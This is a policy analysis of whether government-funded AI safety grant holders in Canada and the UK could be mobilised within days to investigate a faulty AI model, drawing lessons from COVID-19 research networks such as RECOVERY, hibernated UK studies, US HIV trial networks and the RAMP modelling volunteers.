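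This arrangement makes sense because governments use AI systems and sometimes fund the companies that build them. A federal employee who clears a model after a scandal may therefore have more trouble convincing the public than a professor whom no minister can dismiss. Researchers also value their freedom, and some might not apply for grants that made them part of the government's emergency staff. Bengio has gone further than most to protect his freedom. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI systems, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero's structure is meant to shield it from government and market pressure.

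The programme's independence also comes with an openness that could cause trouble in a crisis. Its directors told a webinar that its work would generally be public and open source, according to Lowey. A developer that handed over its logs would want them kept private, and so would an intelligence agency. Grant holders can keep material confidential, but they would need new agreements before seeing it.

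Canadian ministers also pay outside institutions to do particular jobs. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* reports that the government gave Mila responsibility for open-source AI, and gave Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, a $13 million programme to teach the public about AI. Ministers could fund an emergency service in the same way. Judging by Mila's case, setting it up could take months, since the strategy made open-source AI a priority in June 2026 and Mila and the government were still negotiating the money in September.

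### Three institutes, a few directors

In practice a Canadian official would go through the national AI institutes (Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii), where many of the country's senior AI researchers have posts, rather than phone grant holders one by one. Many of these researchers hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, federally funded positions that help pay for professors and their laboratories. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, counted 143 chair holders in May, and BetaKit reported in early June that the government would fund roughly 70 more appointments. The number of people with a tie to CIFAR is therefore several times the number of safety grants, though many chair holders may work on subjects far from safety.

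The safety programme has its own connections to all three institutes. One of its two directors, Nicolas Papernot, works at Vector and the other, Catherine Régis, at Mila. When the programme named its research council in February 2025, the nine other members came from the three institutes, the NRC, the University of British Columbia and CIFAR. An official could call Papernot and Régis, describe the fault, and ask who in Canada knows most about it. Within an hour she might have the names of five good experts and an introduction from somebody they trust. The American consortium, with 190 entries on its list, has no obvious equivalent.

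These contacts cover the technical researchers better than the sociotechnical ones. All ten teams in the first round include someone from Mila, Vector or Amii. In the sociotechnical round, CIFAR lists an institute affiliation for only three of the eight teams, so the directors might take longer to find the right sociologist than the right specialist in adversarial attacks.

The institutes also employ their own safety staff. Amii (2026) describes a five-person Trust and Safety team, set up in 2025 and led by a director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac. Mila's studio works on safeguards for companion chatbots, and Vector's staff have tested the reliability of 11 models. These staff may be easier to get in an emergency than professors, because a director can probably reassign an employee at short notice. But there are not many of them, and their few managers would also be taking calls from journalists,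 companies and provincial governments.

### The other conditions for a fast start

An official who knows whom to call and finds someone with the right skill who agrees to help has met three of the six conditions for getting an expert working by Saturday. The next is the employer's consent, where Canada has an advantage. When a company's model goes wrong, a university has no investigation of its own to staff, and professors control much of their own time outside teaching. Some people in the programme have American employers, though. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins, on leave from Toronto, and one of the sociotechnical teams includes researchers from Cornell and from Goodfire, an AI company.

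Engaging researchers lawfully and getting them access would take longer. CIFAR asks applicants for a faculty post and a CV but not a security clearance, so a professor could join the response team without permission to read much of its material. Someone would also have to settle her pay and legal liability. The institute cannot force developers to open their systems because it has no regulatory powers.

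The developers of most models would also be foreign. The institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models, which would help if the faulty model were Cohere's. If the model came from an American company, the team would depend on that company and possibly on the US government. BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* reports that the Canadian government gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, in June 2026, and that the United States then barred foreign access to it for a time. Anthropic's commitment also gives Mila, Vector and Amii $1 million each in credits to use its models. Researchers could use the credits to put thousands of questions to a public model and look for a pattern in the wrong answers, but the credits do not give them access to the logs or the weights.

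Many of the researchers already work together. Zhijing Jin and Bagheri each work on two projects, one team includes professors from both Mila and Amii, and grant holders meet every year. In an emergency, they would spend less time on introductions than strangers would. But there is no public record of a joint exercise with federal officials, and a professor who is used to having a year for a question would have to learn during the emergency how to give ministers a usable answer in 72 hours.

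## What do the UK AI Security Institute's grants oblige researchers to do?

The British grants are easier to judge than the Canadian ones because the government has published a model of the contract that some grantees sign. It requires grantees to submit monthly reports, keep proper accounts and do the promised research, but not to help in an emergency. One clause lets officials change what a grant pays for, which goes further than the published American and Canadian terms, but it would still be too slow for the Friday case.

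UK AISI has set up three schemes.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks | Open problems in AI security, such as misuse and cyberattacks | Making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control |
| Money | Up to £200,000 a project | £5 million in total, £50,000 to £200,000 a project | £27 million in total, £50,000 to £1 million a project |
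| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |
| Winners | 20 | No public list | 60 |
| Who could lead a project | Organisations in the UK | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |

### How the institute chose its grantees

The Systemic AI Safety Grants pay for research on the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and telephone networks. The institute explained the rules under its old name in *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (AI Safety Institute, 2024). One of its aims was to fund good research groups of which it had "little awareness", and finding such groups would also be useful in an emergency.

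More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. An expert panel assessed the 82, and the institute picked 20 winners, which it announced in 2025. It had reserved the right to shortlist partly at random, so unsuccessful applicants were not necessarily weaker. The institute expected results within about 12 months, so most of the projects have probably finished. It also planned a second phase with larger grants, but does not seem to have opened one.

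The Challenge Fund supports research that is closer to what an emergency team does. It opened in March 2025 with £5 million, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported, and invited work on subjects such as cyberattacks and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. By June it had received over a hundred applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, gives the closing date as 1 August.

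UK AISI does not appear to have published a list of winners. It had turned some applicants down by that summer, when it was encouraging them to apply to the Alignment Project instead. If it spent the whole £5 million, it funded at least 25 teams, so officials may know of some very suitable people whose names are not public. It may also have made few awards or none.

The fund's timetable is too slow for hiring help through a new grant during a crisis. The AI Security Institute's original listing, *AISI Challenge Fund*, allowed up to 12 weeks for each of two decisions and another four weeks to start work. The institute later shortened these periods, but a successful applicant could still wait up to 12 weeks from first application to first meeting, not counting the time it took to sign the contract.

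The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60, or about one application in 13. If the 60 projects share the whole £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, more than twice the maximum Systemic grant.

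The government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but it has not taken place. By August, *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute) said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. For now, no new teams are replacing those whose funding ends, and some of the funding is short-term. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) recommended that projects funded directly by the institute last four to six months. A six-month project that began in March 2026 would have ended in September.

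### What a grantee owes

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes the standard contract for the Alignment Project grants that it funds. The contract is between DSIT and the researcher's employer, usually a university, so the researcher has no contract with the government. If she moves to another university, the grant contract ends.

The employer has to report every month on the project's progress against agreed measures. The department reviews the grant each month, and normally pays only for work that the employer has already done and paid for. Researchers typically have a monthly call with a research sponsor, a UK AISI scientist who follows the project. At the end they hand in a final report and whatever they promised to produce, which might be a paper, software or a set of experiments.

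Before awarding a grant, the institute checks that the organisation is legally registered and financially sound and shows no signs of fraud. These checks protect public money, but they don't cover whether a particular researcher could see classified material or owns shares in an AI company.

The rules on publication vary by programme. Holders of Systemic grants must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. For the Alignment Project, the institute expected to decide the publication rules case by case, depending on who funded the work and how sensitive it was.

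For seven years after a grant ends, government auditors can ask to see the employer's records and speak to its staff about how it spent the money. The employer must also meet reasonable requests for visits, photographs and case studies that help DSIT promote its work. DSIT wrote the contract for research, and it does not mention urgent advice or secondment (lending an employee to another organisation). Since the contract covers other remote possibilities, this omission is probably not an oversight.

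### Could officials redirect a grant?

The clause closest to a call-up lets the department change the funded work, including its scope and the size of the grant, with "reasonable written notice". Grantees have no equivalent right.

Suppose a university team holds one of these grants, and at 8 p.m. on the Friday an official emails the university to say that the project is now about the faulty hospital model. Under the contract, an email that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as received on the next working day, so the notice takes effect on Monday at the earliest, the day the ministers' deadline runs out.

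The university might also object that a weekend is not reasonable notice for a completely different project. If it refused, the department could suspend or reduce the grant, demand money back or end the contract, but none of these steps would get a researcher working on the logs on Saturday morning. The department would first have to give the university a fair chance to fix any breach that the university could put right. The university could also leave the contract with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks.

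The clause would be more useful in an emergency that lasted months. Officials could then agree on new work with a willing team and increase its grant to pay for it, much as research funders redirected grants during the pandemic. The work would still have to be research, so tracing a fault through a model's training data would probably qualify, but staffing a helpline for hospitals would not.

For shorter jobs, the rules on costs let a research grant pay for expert scientific advice that informs government policy, meetings with ministers about the scheme, and evidence to parliamentary committees. If a grantee spent Saturday explaining to officials how a model can pick up hidden faults, her university could probably claim for her hours. Neither a CRADA nor a Canadian grant would normally pay for that. But the British rule only permits her to advise, so she could decline.

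Two other terms affect what would happen if she accepted. DSIT gets a permanent, free licence to support other projects with anything the team produces during the grant. If the team had built a program for finding hidden faults, UK AISI could run it that night without waiting for anyone at the university. But someone at the institute would need to know how it worked, and research software often comes with poor instructions.

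Under the other term, DSIT accepts no liability for the funded work, and the university must compensate the department for losses that result from the university's own actions in carrying it out. Wrong advice to switch off a model used in a hospital could do great harm. If the emergency work counted as part of the grant, the university would carry much of that risk. Otherwise, the work would have no agreed terms. A cautious university lawyer would want a separate agreement in either case, and would be hard to reach outside working hours.

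### Grantees abroad and money from elsewhere

Researchers in 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, but the winners come from eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's announcement of the winners described three projects to show the range, all led from North America. One is at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, another is at Stanford, and the third is led by economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems.

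These researchers might gladly help with a fault that affected only British hospitals. If the same model were also failing in the United States, American officials would be calling Stanford and MIT too, and a British grant does not entitle the British government to the researchers' help first. Foreign researchers would probably also find it harder to get British security clearance.

One advantage of distance is that a team in California could take the British night shift without losing sleep, since 8 p.m. in London is noon there. This only helps with material that the developer and the British government are willing to send abroad.

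DSIT's contract applies only to the projects that DSIT pays for, and the other funders can set their own terms. CIFAR, for example, pays for four Canadian projects, so British officials who wanted to redirect one of them would have to ask CIFAR. Companies could receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, which ties them to an investor rather than to a government.

Some of the funders build AI models. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the scheme. If OpenAI had built the faulty model, a scientist whose salary came out of its contribution would look compromised, however honest she was. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so a developer may have helped to choose a project as well as pay for it. UK AISI could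 keep a list of which funder pays each researcher, so that officials wouldn't have to ask them individually during an emergency.

The Systemic grants are tied much more closely to the UK. Only a UK organisation could lead a project, at most 30 per cent of the money could go abroad, and a foreign partner could not take over if the UK lead dropped out. A few teams have overseas members, for instance at McGill University in Montréal and Queensland University of Technology. If an emergency hit several countries at once, these 20 teams would be more dependable than the 60 in the Alignment Project, even though the Systemic grants were smaller and many have probably ended.

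### Which emergencies the grantees could help with

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who run the Stanford project, work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. The team's method, Energy Conserving Descent, makes training follow a known probability distribution. The team wants to find out whether the method works at a meaningful scale, and whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions (those at odds with what people intend) towards more complex, aligned ones.

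Haris Shuaib holds a Systemic grant at the company Newton's Tree. His project, Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight, is about introducing large language models into medical work and supervising them.

On the Friday night, officials should call Shuaib first. Somebody has to find out which wards use the model, what they use it for, and whether staff can manage without it. If doctors rely on it to summarise patients' records, switching it off at two in the morning could also be dangerous. Shuaib has studied how clinicians supervise these models, so he would know what to ask, even if he could not say what had gone wrong inside this one.

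Silverstein and Ganguli could contribute as able scientists, but their project would do little to prepare them for that weekend's work. It might become useful weeks later, if the developer had to retrain the model and ministers asked whether the new version would have the same fault. It would be even more useful in a slow crisis, such as several companies finding that their training methods kept producing models with the same dangerous tendency. Even then, the method would first have to work on models of commercial size.

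Much of the Alignment Project is a long-term bet of this kind. UK AISI looked beyond computer science, and the winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. This is a sensible way to fund a young field, but it means the institute's biggest scheme is not its best source of emergency staff. Several of the smaller Systemic projects fit particular emergencies better, though the matches below are judgements based mainly on the projects' titles.

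| Emergency | Systemic grant holders | What they might know |
|---|---|---|
| A language model misleads doctors | Haris Shuaib, Newton's Tree | How hospitals use these models and can supervise them |
| An AI system fails at a dangerous industrial site | Martin Thomson and Richard Waine, Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square | How to use AI safely in high-hazard work |
| AI agents disrupt a telephone network | Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami and Maryam Hafeez, University of Leeds | How agents make decisions and cooperate in telecoms |
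| Fake content stirs up unrest after an attack | Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, Alan Turing Institute | How AI-made disinformation can lead to disorder |
| An AI agent does damage on the computer it controls | Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi, University of Oxford | How to test agents that operate computers |
| Any of these, once the immediate danger has passed | Carl Macrae, University of Nottingham | How to investigate an AI incident and learn from it |

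None of the 20 titles mentions electricity, although UK AISI names energy grids among the systems that AI could disrupt. If an AI system caused a power cut, the industrial safety team would probably be the nearest match. It includes the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The centre's staff already work for the state, so officials could call the regulator for help and would hardly need the grant.

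### What the institute learns about its researchers

The grants help most with the first of the six conditions, that the institute knows the expert by name. Each team on the Alignment Project's shortlist worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks to improve its proposal. UK AISI's staff have therefore worked with 101 teams, including 41 that did not get a grant.

The sponsor learns more about the winners through the monthly calls. By the end of a six-month project, the sponsor may have spoken to the team half a dozen times and will have a fair idea of whether its leader answers messages and admits mistakes, and which postdoctoral researcher does the actual work. This knowledge, which a list of publications doesn't provide, would help a great deal in deciding whom to trust with a hard problem at short notice.

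The institute may be less free to use what it knows about unsuccessful applicants. The public research funders that processed the Systemic applications promised to use personal information only to process them. A sponsor can remember a strong applicant and look up her number, but turning the application files into an emergency call list might require every applicant's consent. The application form could reasonably ask for it, and most applicants would probably agree.

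It is hard to tell whether grants lead to closer work with the institute, though UK AISI meant them to. In *Grants*, it promised Challenge Fund researchers that they would work alongside its experts and that their results might feed into its tests of real models. But there is no clear public case of a grantee who later joined the institute or went there on secondment. This is only weak evidence that grants don't lead to closer work, because most of the projects are recent and people often change jobs without an announcement.

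The nearest example is Bengio, who sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board while LawZero holds one of its grants. But he is one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and British officials would have been able to reach him without a grant. Oxford is a weaker example. UK AISI has recruited senior people from the university, which is also involved in three of the 20 Systemic projects, so some grantees there probably have former colleagues at the institute. Those friendships may do more than a contract to persuade someone to help in an emergency.

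Other governments know many of the same people. Bengio is on Canada's list as well as Britain's. Another adviser to the Alignment Project, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which belongs to the NIST AI Consortium. A third, Zico Kolter, heads a department at Carnegie Mellon, which has a separate agreement with US CAISI. At least six of the board's seven members work in North America. If each government counted these experts as part of its own surge capacity, several governments would call on some of the same people at the same time in a worldwide emergency.

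### Getting from the phone call to the logs

If a grantee agreed to help, her employer would have to release her from her usual work. The official would know whom to ask, because DSIT's contract in the grant file names a representative who can make decisions for the organisation and a more senior contact for disputes. Neither has promised to release anyone. A small company like Newton's Tree may find it harder than a university to spare someone, because it might be busy answering hospitals' questions about the same fault.

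The next problem is access to the developer's logs. DSIT's contract already obliges grantees to keep the department's information confidential, so officials would not have to write a new agreement from scratch. However, grantees may share that information only with people who are directly involved in the funded work and need to know it. An official would first have to decide whether the emergency was part of that work, and the developer would have to agree to let outsiders see its data.

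Many jobs do not require the logs. UK AISI has priority access to leading models and could let outsiders suggest tests for its staff to run. The Alignment Project can also give grantees cloud computing, credits for using commercial models and, where security requires it, dedicated hardware. A team with these resources could start within hours to look for patterns in the wrong answers, if the institute let it use the credits outside its project.

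Systemic grant holders had to meet regularly to present their research to one another, but they did not have to rehearse for an emergency. The Alignment Project's grants do not cover training, because teams should already have the skills they need, and this makes rehearsals harder to arrange. A university that sent three researchers to a one-day emergency exercise would probably have to pay for their time itself.

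## What happened when research networks were called on in earlier emergencies?

Medical researchers have ties to government much like those of AI grant holders, and in early 2020 British and American officials needed many of them at once. Some had agreed years earlier what they would do in a pandemic. Others worked in trial networks that the government already paid for, or answered an appeal for help. COVID-19 tested several kinds of surge pool in the same emergency, and some started work much faster than others.

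### Britain's dormant studies

The British arrangement grew out of research delays during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder of clinical research, funded studies quickly. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how some still finished too late to make much early difference to patients. Researchers had lost time while the NIHR called for and assessed proposals, and while ethics committees and regulators considered the plans. By contrast, a team with separate funding from 2008 published its results within weeks of Britain's first two cases.

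In 2012 the NIHR funded nine studies so that these slow steps would be done before an emergency. The teams wrote their protocols (detailed plans for running a study), obtained approvals, arranged how they would collect data and ran pilots where these made sense. They then put the studies on hold until a pandemic. One team planned to test whether the steroid dexamethasone saved the lives of people in hospital with influenza. Another wanted to find the best way for crowded emergency departments to identify patients who would become severely ill.

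Keeping a study dormant took a lot of work. Hospital research administrators kept trying to close the studies, and the teams had to explain repeatedly that they were meant to be inactive. One team had built its data collection on a records system that family doctors gradually stopped using, so it had to add a second. It also ran its study every winter at 5 to 20 general practices to keep the procedures working. The steroid team rehearsed its own activation and learned that it needed deputies for its key people, including the chief investigator. In 2018 the teams also agreed to adapt their studies to new infections other than influenza, which was fortunate because a coronavirus caused the next pandemic.

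*The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers activated eight of the portfolio's nine studies for COVID-19. Calum Semple's team at Liverpool started collecting data on hospital patients on 17 January 2020, according to *Outcome of COVID-19 in hospitalised immunocompromised patients*. By the end of March, the team had enrolled more than 3,250 people and was sending results to the government's scientific advisers. It eventually enrolled over 300,000 people at 306 hospitals and other facilities.

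The early paperwork saved the emergency-department team time. An ethics committee had approved its influenza study in June 2012. The committee approved the COVID-19 version on 23 March 2020, and the team enrolled its first patients three days later. By 28 May it had data on 22,485 people from 70 emergency departments, which it used to build a score for predicting severe illness (*Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults*).

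The steroid trial became part of RECOVERY, a much larger British trial that compared several COVID-19 treatments. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. They had enrolled 11,303 people by 8 June, and on 16 June they announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths. Most of the benefit was among patients who needed ventilation or oxygen, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

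The dormant trial only partly explains this. It would have given some patients a placebo without telling patients or doctors who had received it, whereas in RECOVERY both knew which treatment each patient was getting. The investigators therefore had to design much of RECOVERY in March 2020.

Britain's RECOVERY trial had a large workforce to run it. On 16 March 2020 the health department told all NIHR-funded staff to put national COVID-19 studies first, and the NIHR later paused setting up most other studies, as *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK* describes. A research nurse who had been preparing a cancer trial could therefore move to RECOVERY without changing employer or losing pay. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of how several countries' research systems performed, also attributes Britain's speed largely to networks and capacity that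 existed before the pandemic.

Andrew Hayward's team at University College London planned the one study that never started. It would have measured the spread of infection by adding questions and blood samples to the Health Survey for England, an annual household survey that the team did not run. Simpson and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that this would work only if the survey continued through a pandemic. In 2020 the survey's organisers cancelled fieldwork because of social distancing, and the team could not collect its samples in time.

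The people who judged this scheme a success also led its studies. They counted an Edinburgh study of vaccines and treatments as activated even though it was still waiting for ethical and privacy permissions to use extra data. Still, the dates for the Liverpool and emergency-department studies are good evidence that work done years earlier can save months.

### The American HIV networks

The United States relied more on a large existing workforce than on plans for a pandemic. For years, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had funded networks of clinics that tested ways to prevent and treat HIV and other infections. Officials conceived the COVID-19 Prevention Network in April 2020 and formally created it in May by joining four of these networks (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*), three of which worked on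 HIV.

Staff at these clinics already knew how to do most of the work, because a COVID-19 vaccine trial has the same steps as an HIV vaccine trial. In both, they recruit volunteers, give some the vaccine and others a placebo, take blood samples and record who becomes infected. The clinics had also built up contacts in local communities over decades, which helped them recruit people whom medical trials often miss. In four of the trials, 47 per cent of the participants at the network's American sites came from racial and ethnic minorities.

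The network ran five large vaccine trials with a total of 136,382 participants. Researchers agreed on similar definitions of illness and statistical methods so that they could compare the vaccines. A single 11-member safety board monitored all five trials and could apply what it learned from one to the others. The vaccines' efficacy in the main analyses ranged from about 65 to 94 per cent. The most effective, Moderna's, had emergency authorisation by December 2020, seven months after the network's formal start.

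*Rapid Development of a Registry to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* reports that more than 650,000 people joined an online registry the network built to find participants. They were volunteering to try a vaccine, so their number doesn't show how many experts would volunteer in an emergency. The 1,094 people who trained to use the registry better indicate the size of the workforce, though they were only part of it.

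Money also helps explain the speed. The US government put billions of dollars into vaccine development through Operation Warp Speed. The manufacturers sponsored the trials and brought in contract research companies, whose sites worked alongside the network's own. The HIV clinics made a fast start possible, but they might have achieved much less on their ordinary budgets.

Elsewhere, American officials first had to find out who was available. ACTIV, a partnership between government and industry on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines, set up a group to inventory trial networks. The group assessed 54 networks, with more than 647 sites, between March 2020 and March 2021, according to *ACTIV trials*, a paper on trial design. Even in medicine, officials could not assume that grant holders would take part. A companion paper on running the trials, also called *ACTIV trials*, describes how ACTIV interviewed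 research groups that already had federal money to ask whether they were willing.

### The modellers who volunteered

By March 2020, SPI-M, the expert group of epidemic modellers that advised the British government, could not keep up with the demand for forecasts. On 25 March, Cambridge professor Mike Cates asked EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, to help the Royal Society recruit volunteers. They had set up Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) by 27 March, according to EPCC's newsletter.

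The organisers had received more than 1,800 replies when they closed their survey about a week later. Around half came from individuals and half from teams, some of which offered the equivalent of several full-time staff. It took time to put these volunteers to work. The Royal Society's *RAPID ASSISTANCE IN MODELLING THE PANDEMIC*, a page of updates for them, reports that the organisers had matched about 70 people to urgent requests from the official modelling teams by 16 April, and that at least 200 were working directly on research projects by 15 June.

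The 200 people with research roles by mid-June equalled about 11 per cent of the 1,800 replies, but they were a smaller share of the people those replies represented, because many came from teams. If the average team had five members, the replies represented 5,400 people, about one in 27 of whom had a research role. More people helped in smaller ways. By then, the scheme's online forums for discussing new papers had over 300 members, and more than 100 experts were reviewing research for the government, though not all of them had necessarily answered the first appeal.

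The organisers had plenty of able people, but the modelling teams wanted specific skills, such as experience with a less common programming language, and the organisers gave priority to people who could spare a large part of their week. Whole university departments offered to help with coding, but there were too few epidemic-modelling teams to take them on.

*Improving modelling for epidemic responses* (Sherratt, Carnegie and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 workshop where modellers who had worked on the British response recalled that important tasks often depended on one or two colleagues. Even when extra staff were available, the pace of the work made it hard to train them and hand over tasks. The workshop had only 27 participants, all of whom chose to attend, so it does not represent every modeller. But the participants' account fits the slow placement of RAMP's volunteers.

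Volunteers who built new models also struggled to get detailed data on patients. RAMP's organisers called this a "serious bottleneck" in May. In August they reported that it had so far limited the new models' ability to inform policy directly.

The volunteers still did a lot of useful work. In *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (2022), Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave the existing modelling groups more than 15 person-years of help. If all of that fell within the scheme's original four months, it equals about 45 people working full time, the same as the number of places in the Friday case. Volunteers adapted and sped up existing programs and tested the Imperial College model for errors. By August the review group had commissioned rapid reviews of over 40 reports. Cates adds in EPCC's *RAMP* (2022) that volunteers gave even more time to independent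 modelling projects than to the official teams.

RAMP did all this without a budget of its own, but it needed a lot of unpaid management. Cates wrote for Trinity College Cambridge that chairing the scheme was a full-time job, as he had expected.

Ackland and colleagues, who helped to run the scheme, conclude that Britain has thousands of experts who could start work within days if somebody can organise them fast enough. The scheme's record supports the need for fast organisation more than the claim that experts could start within days. People offered help within days, but the organisers needed about three weeks to match the first 70.

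A narrower appeal went more smoothly. In May 2020 a Scottish-led group of about 150 modellers and software developers, formed within RAMP, asked for data visualisation specialists. More than 20 came forward from 11 universities and two companies, according to *Visualization for epidemiological modelling*, and the organisers set up seven groups for them to work in. The modellers had asked for one skill and could show the newcomers where to use it.

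### Supercomputers and the people who run them

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave researchers access to some of the world's most powerful computers. By May 2020 its providers included the US Department of Energy, NASA, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Using Bayesian Optimization to Accelerate Virtual Screening for the Discovery of Therapeutics* (2020). The paper covers one use of the machines, searching large collections of existing drugs for any that might act against the virus. Its method requires less computing, so scientists who couldn't get time on a supercomputer could run the search on a smaller computer.

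*Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper on preparing for future pandemics, credits the consortium with showing how valuable this computing power was. But it calls the consortium an ad hoc effort that took a lot of work to set up and run, and argues that experts in software, data and computer systems should be "on call" to help researchers use such machines. A biologist given a week on a supercomputer may waste most of it if nobody helps her adapt her program to the machine. An organiser therefore has to match each request to a suitable machine and to someone who knows it. The same applies to the cloud computing that UK AISI can offer its grantees.

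### Why offers overstate turnout

RAMP's figures show how many volunteers the organisers could use, but not how many would have turned up if the organisers had asked all of them to start on Monday. That number would probably also have been well below the number of offers.

People may offer help without saying how much time they have. Someone who ticks a box in a survey may mean an hour in the evening, while the organiser hopes for three full weeks. RAMP's organisers expected to direct people with little time to reading papers and moderating discussions, because those jobs were easy to divide.

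An emergency can also make willing people unavailable. When Simpson and colleagues planned for a pandemic, they expected a shortage of research nurses because some would fall ill and hospitals would move others to the wards. These nurses might still want to help with a study. If surveyed a year earlier, they would probably have agreed to help without considering that they might be ill or needed more on the wards.

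Job and career pressures also draw researchers back to their usual work. Sherratt and colleagues report that many modellers had short contracts and felt that their employers gave them too little support. Some contributed to confidential reports that they could not publicly take credit for. A researcher whose contract ends in six months might gladly help the government for a fortnight, but after that she would need to publish work that helps her find her next job.

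Offers also go out of date. In April 2020 RAMP's organisers told large teams that they might contact them later and would understand if the offers no longer stood. They also planned to check that volunteers were still on the mailing list before approaching them. The number of people who once expressed interest is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how many will come.

### What made some networks quick to use

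The times in the table have different starting points, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Case | In place beforehand | Who paid the people doing the work | How soon it got going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-department study | An approved protocol and a pilot | Mainly existing employers and research funders | First patients 3 days after approval of the COVID-19 version |
| RECOVERY | A dormant steroid trial and a national research workforce | Mainly existing employers and research funders | First patient 10 days after drafting began |
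| COVID-19 Prevention Network | Four trial networks with clinics and laboratories | The US government and vaccine manufacturers | Formal start about a month after the idea |
| RAMP | An expert group, but no volunteer scheme | Existing employers, or nobody | About 70 matches in three weeks |

An agreed protocol helps because newcomers do not have to ask an overworked expert what to do. Staff in 70 emergency departments could collect the same information because the Sheffield team had already designed the study. RAMP's volunteers, by contrast, often had to wait until somebody worked out a task for them. RECOVERY shows that a protocol can also be written and approved in days if regulators act quickly and the investigators know their field. But its investigators could not have trained a national workforce of research nurses in those ten days.

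The quick networks also had a centre that could make decisions for everyone. The COVID-19 Prevention Network's statisticians worked with all five trials, and its clinics didn't each have to negotiate how to define a case of COVID-19. RAMP had to create its centre during the crisis. Ackland and colleagues think this worked because scientists trusted the Royal Society as a body outside politics, and few organisations could have replaced it.

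Funding helped most when researchers could redirect it without a new application. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, a funder's account, describes how scientists with core funding, which supports a whole research centre instead of one project, switched to COVID-19 very quickly. A virus research centre in Glasgow sequenced and analysed the virus from Scotland's first confirmed case within 48 hours. This is the clearest example of a research group producing an answer within the 72 hours that ministers allow in the Friday case. A CIFAR grant holder would find it harder to respond that quickly because her money is tied to one project.

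The Glasgow scientists were also doing work very close to their normal jobs, as were the HIV clinics that tested vaccines and the RAMP volunteers who reviewed papers or improved other people's code. Ackland and colleagues note that much of the day-to-day modelling work needed no previous experience of epidemics. A person who can speed up a physics simulation can often speed up an epidemic model, as long as someone who understands the model checks the result.

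The fastest cases had most of these advantages, so it's impossible to tell how much each one contributed. The comparison with 2009 suggests that money alone was not enough. The NIHR had money to give then and moved quickly, but some of the results still came too late.

### How an AI emergency would differ

The pandemic lasted long enough for slow arrangements to help. A volunteer who joined a modelling team in May 2020 could still be useful for a year. But 72 hours after Cates asked for help, RAMP was still collecting offers. In the Friday case, a volunteer scheme on the same timetable would place its first large group of experts more than two weeks after ministers had decided. Semple's team had about ten weeks between its activation and the end of March, and the three-day start in the emergency departments came after doctors had watched the virus spread for months.

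Many RAMP volunteers were also on furlough or had spare time at home because of lockdown, and most could use their usual research computers. In an emergency caused by a faulty AI model, most experts would still have their usual jobs to do.

Medical researchers also had well-tested methods. Clinical trials have followed much the same logic for decades, and in February 2020 SPI-M already had most of the expertise that the modelling required. AI researchers have good routines for red-teaming a model but no equally settled way to find out why a large model has begun to fail, so a protocol for that would be harder to write in advance. Still, the dormant studies were designed for influenza, and most of them adapted to a different virus. Even if an AI team could not predict the fault, it could settle in advance who leads, how to handle confidential logs and which tests to run first.

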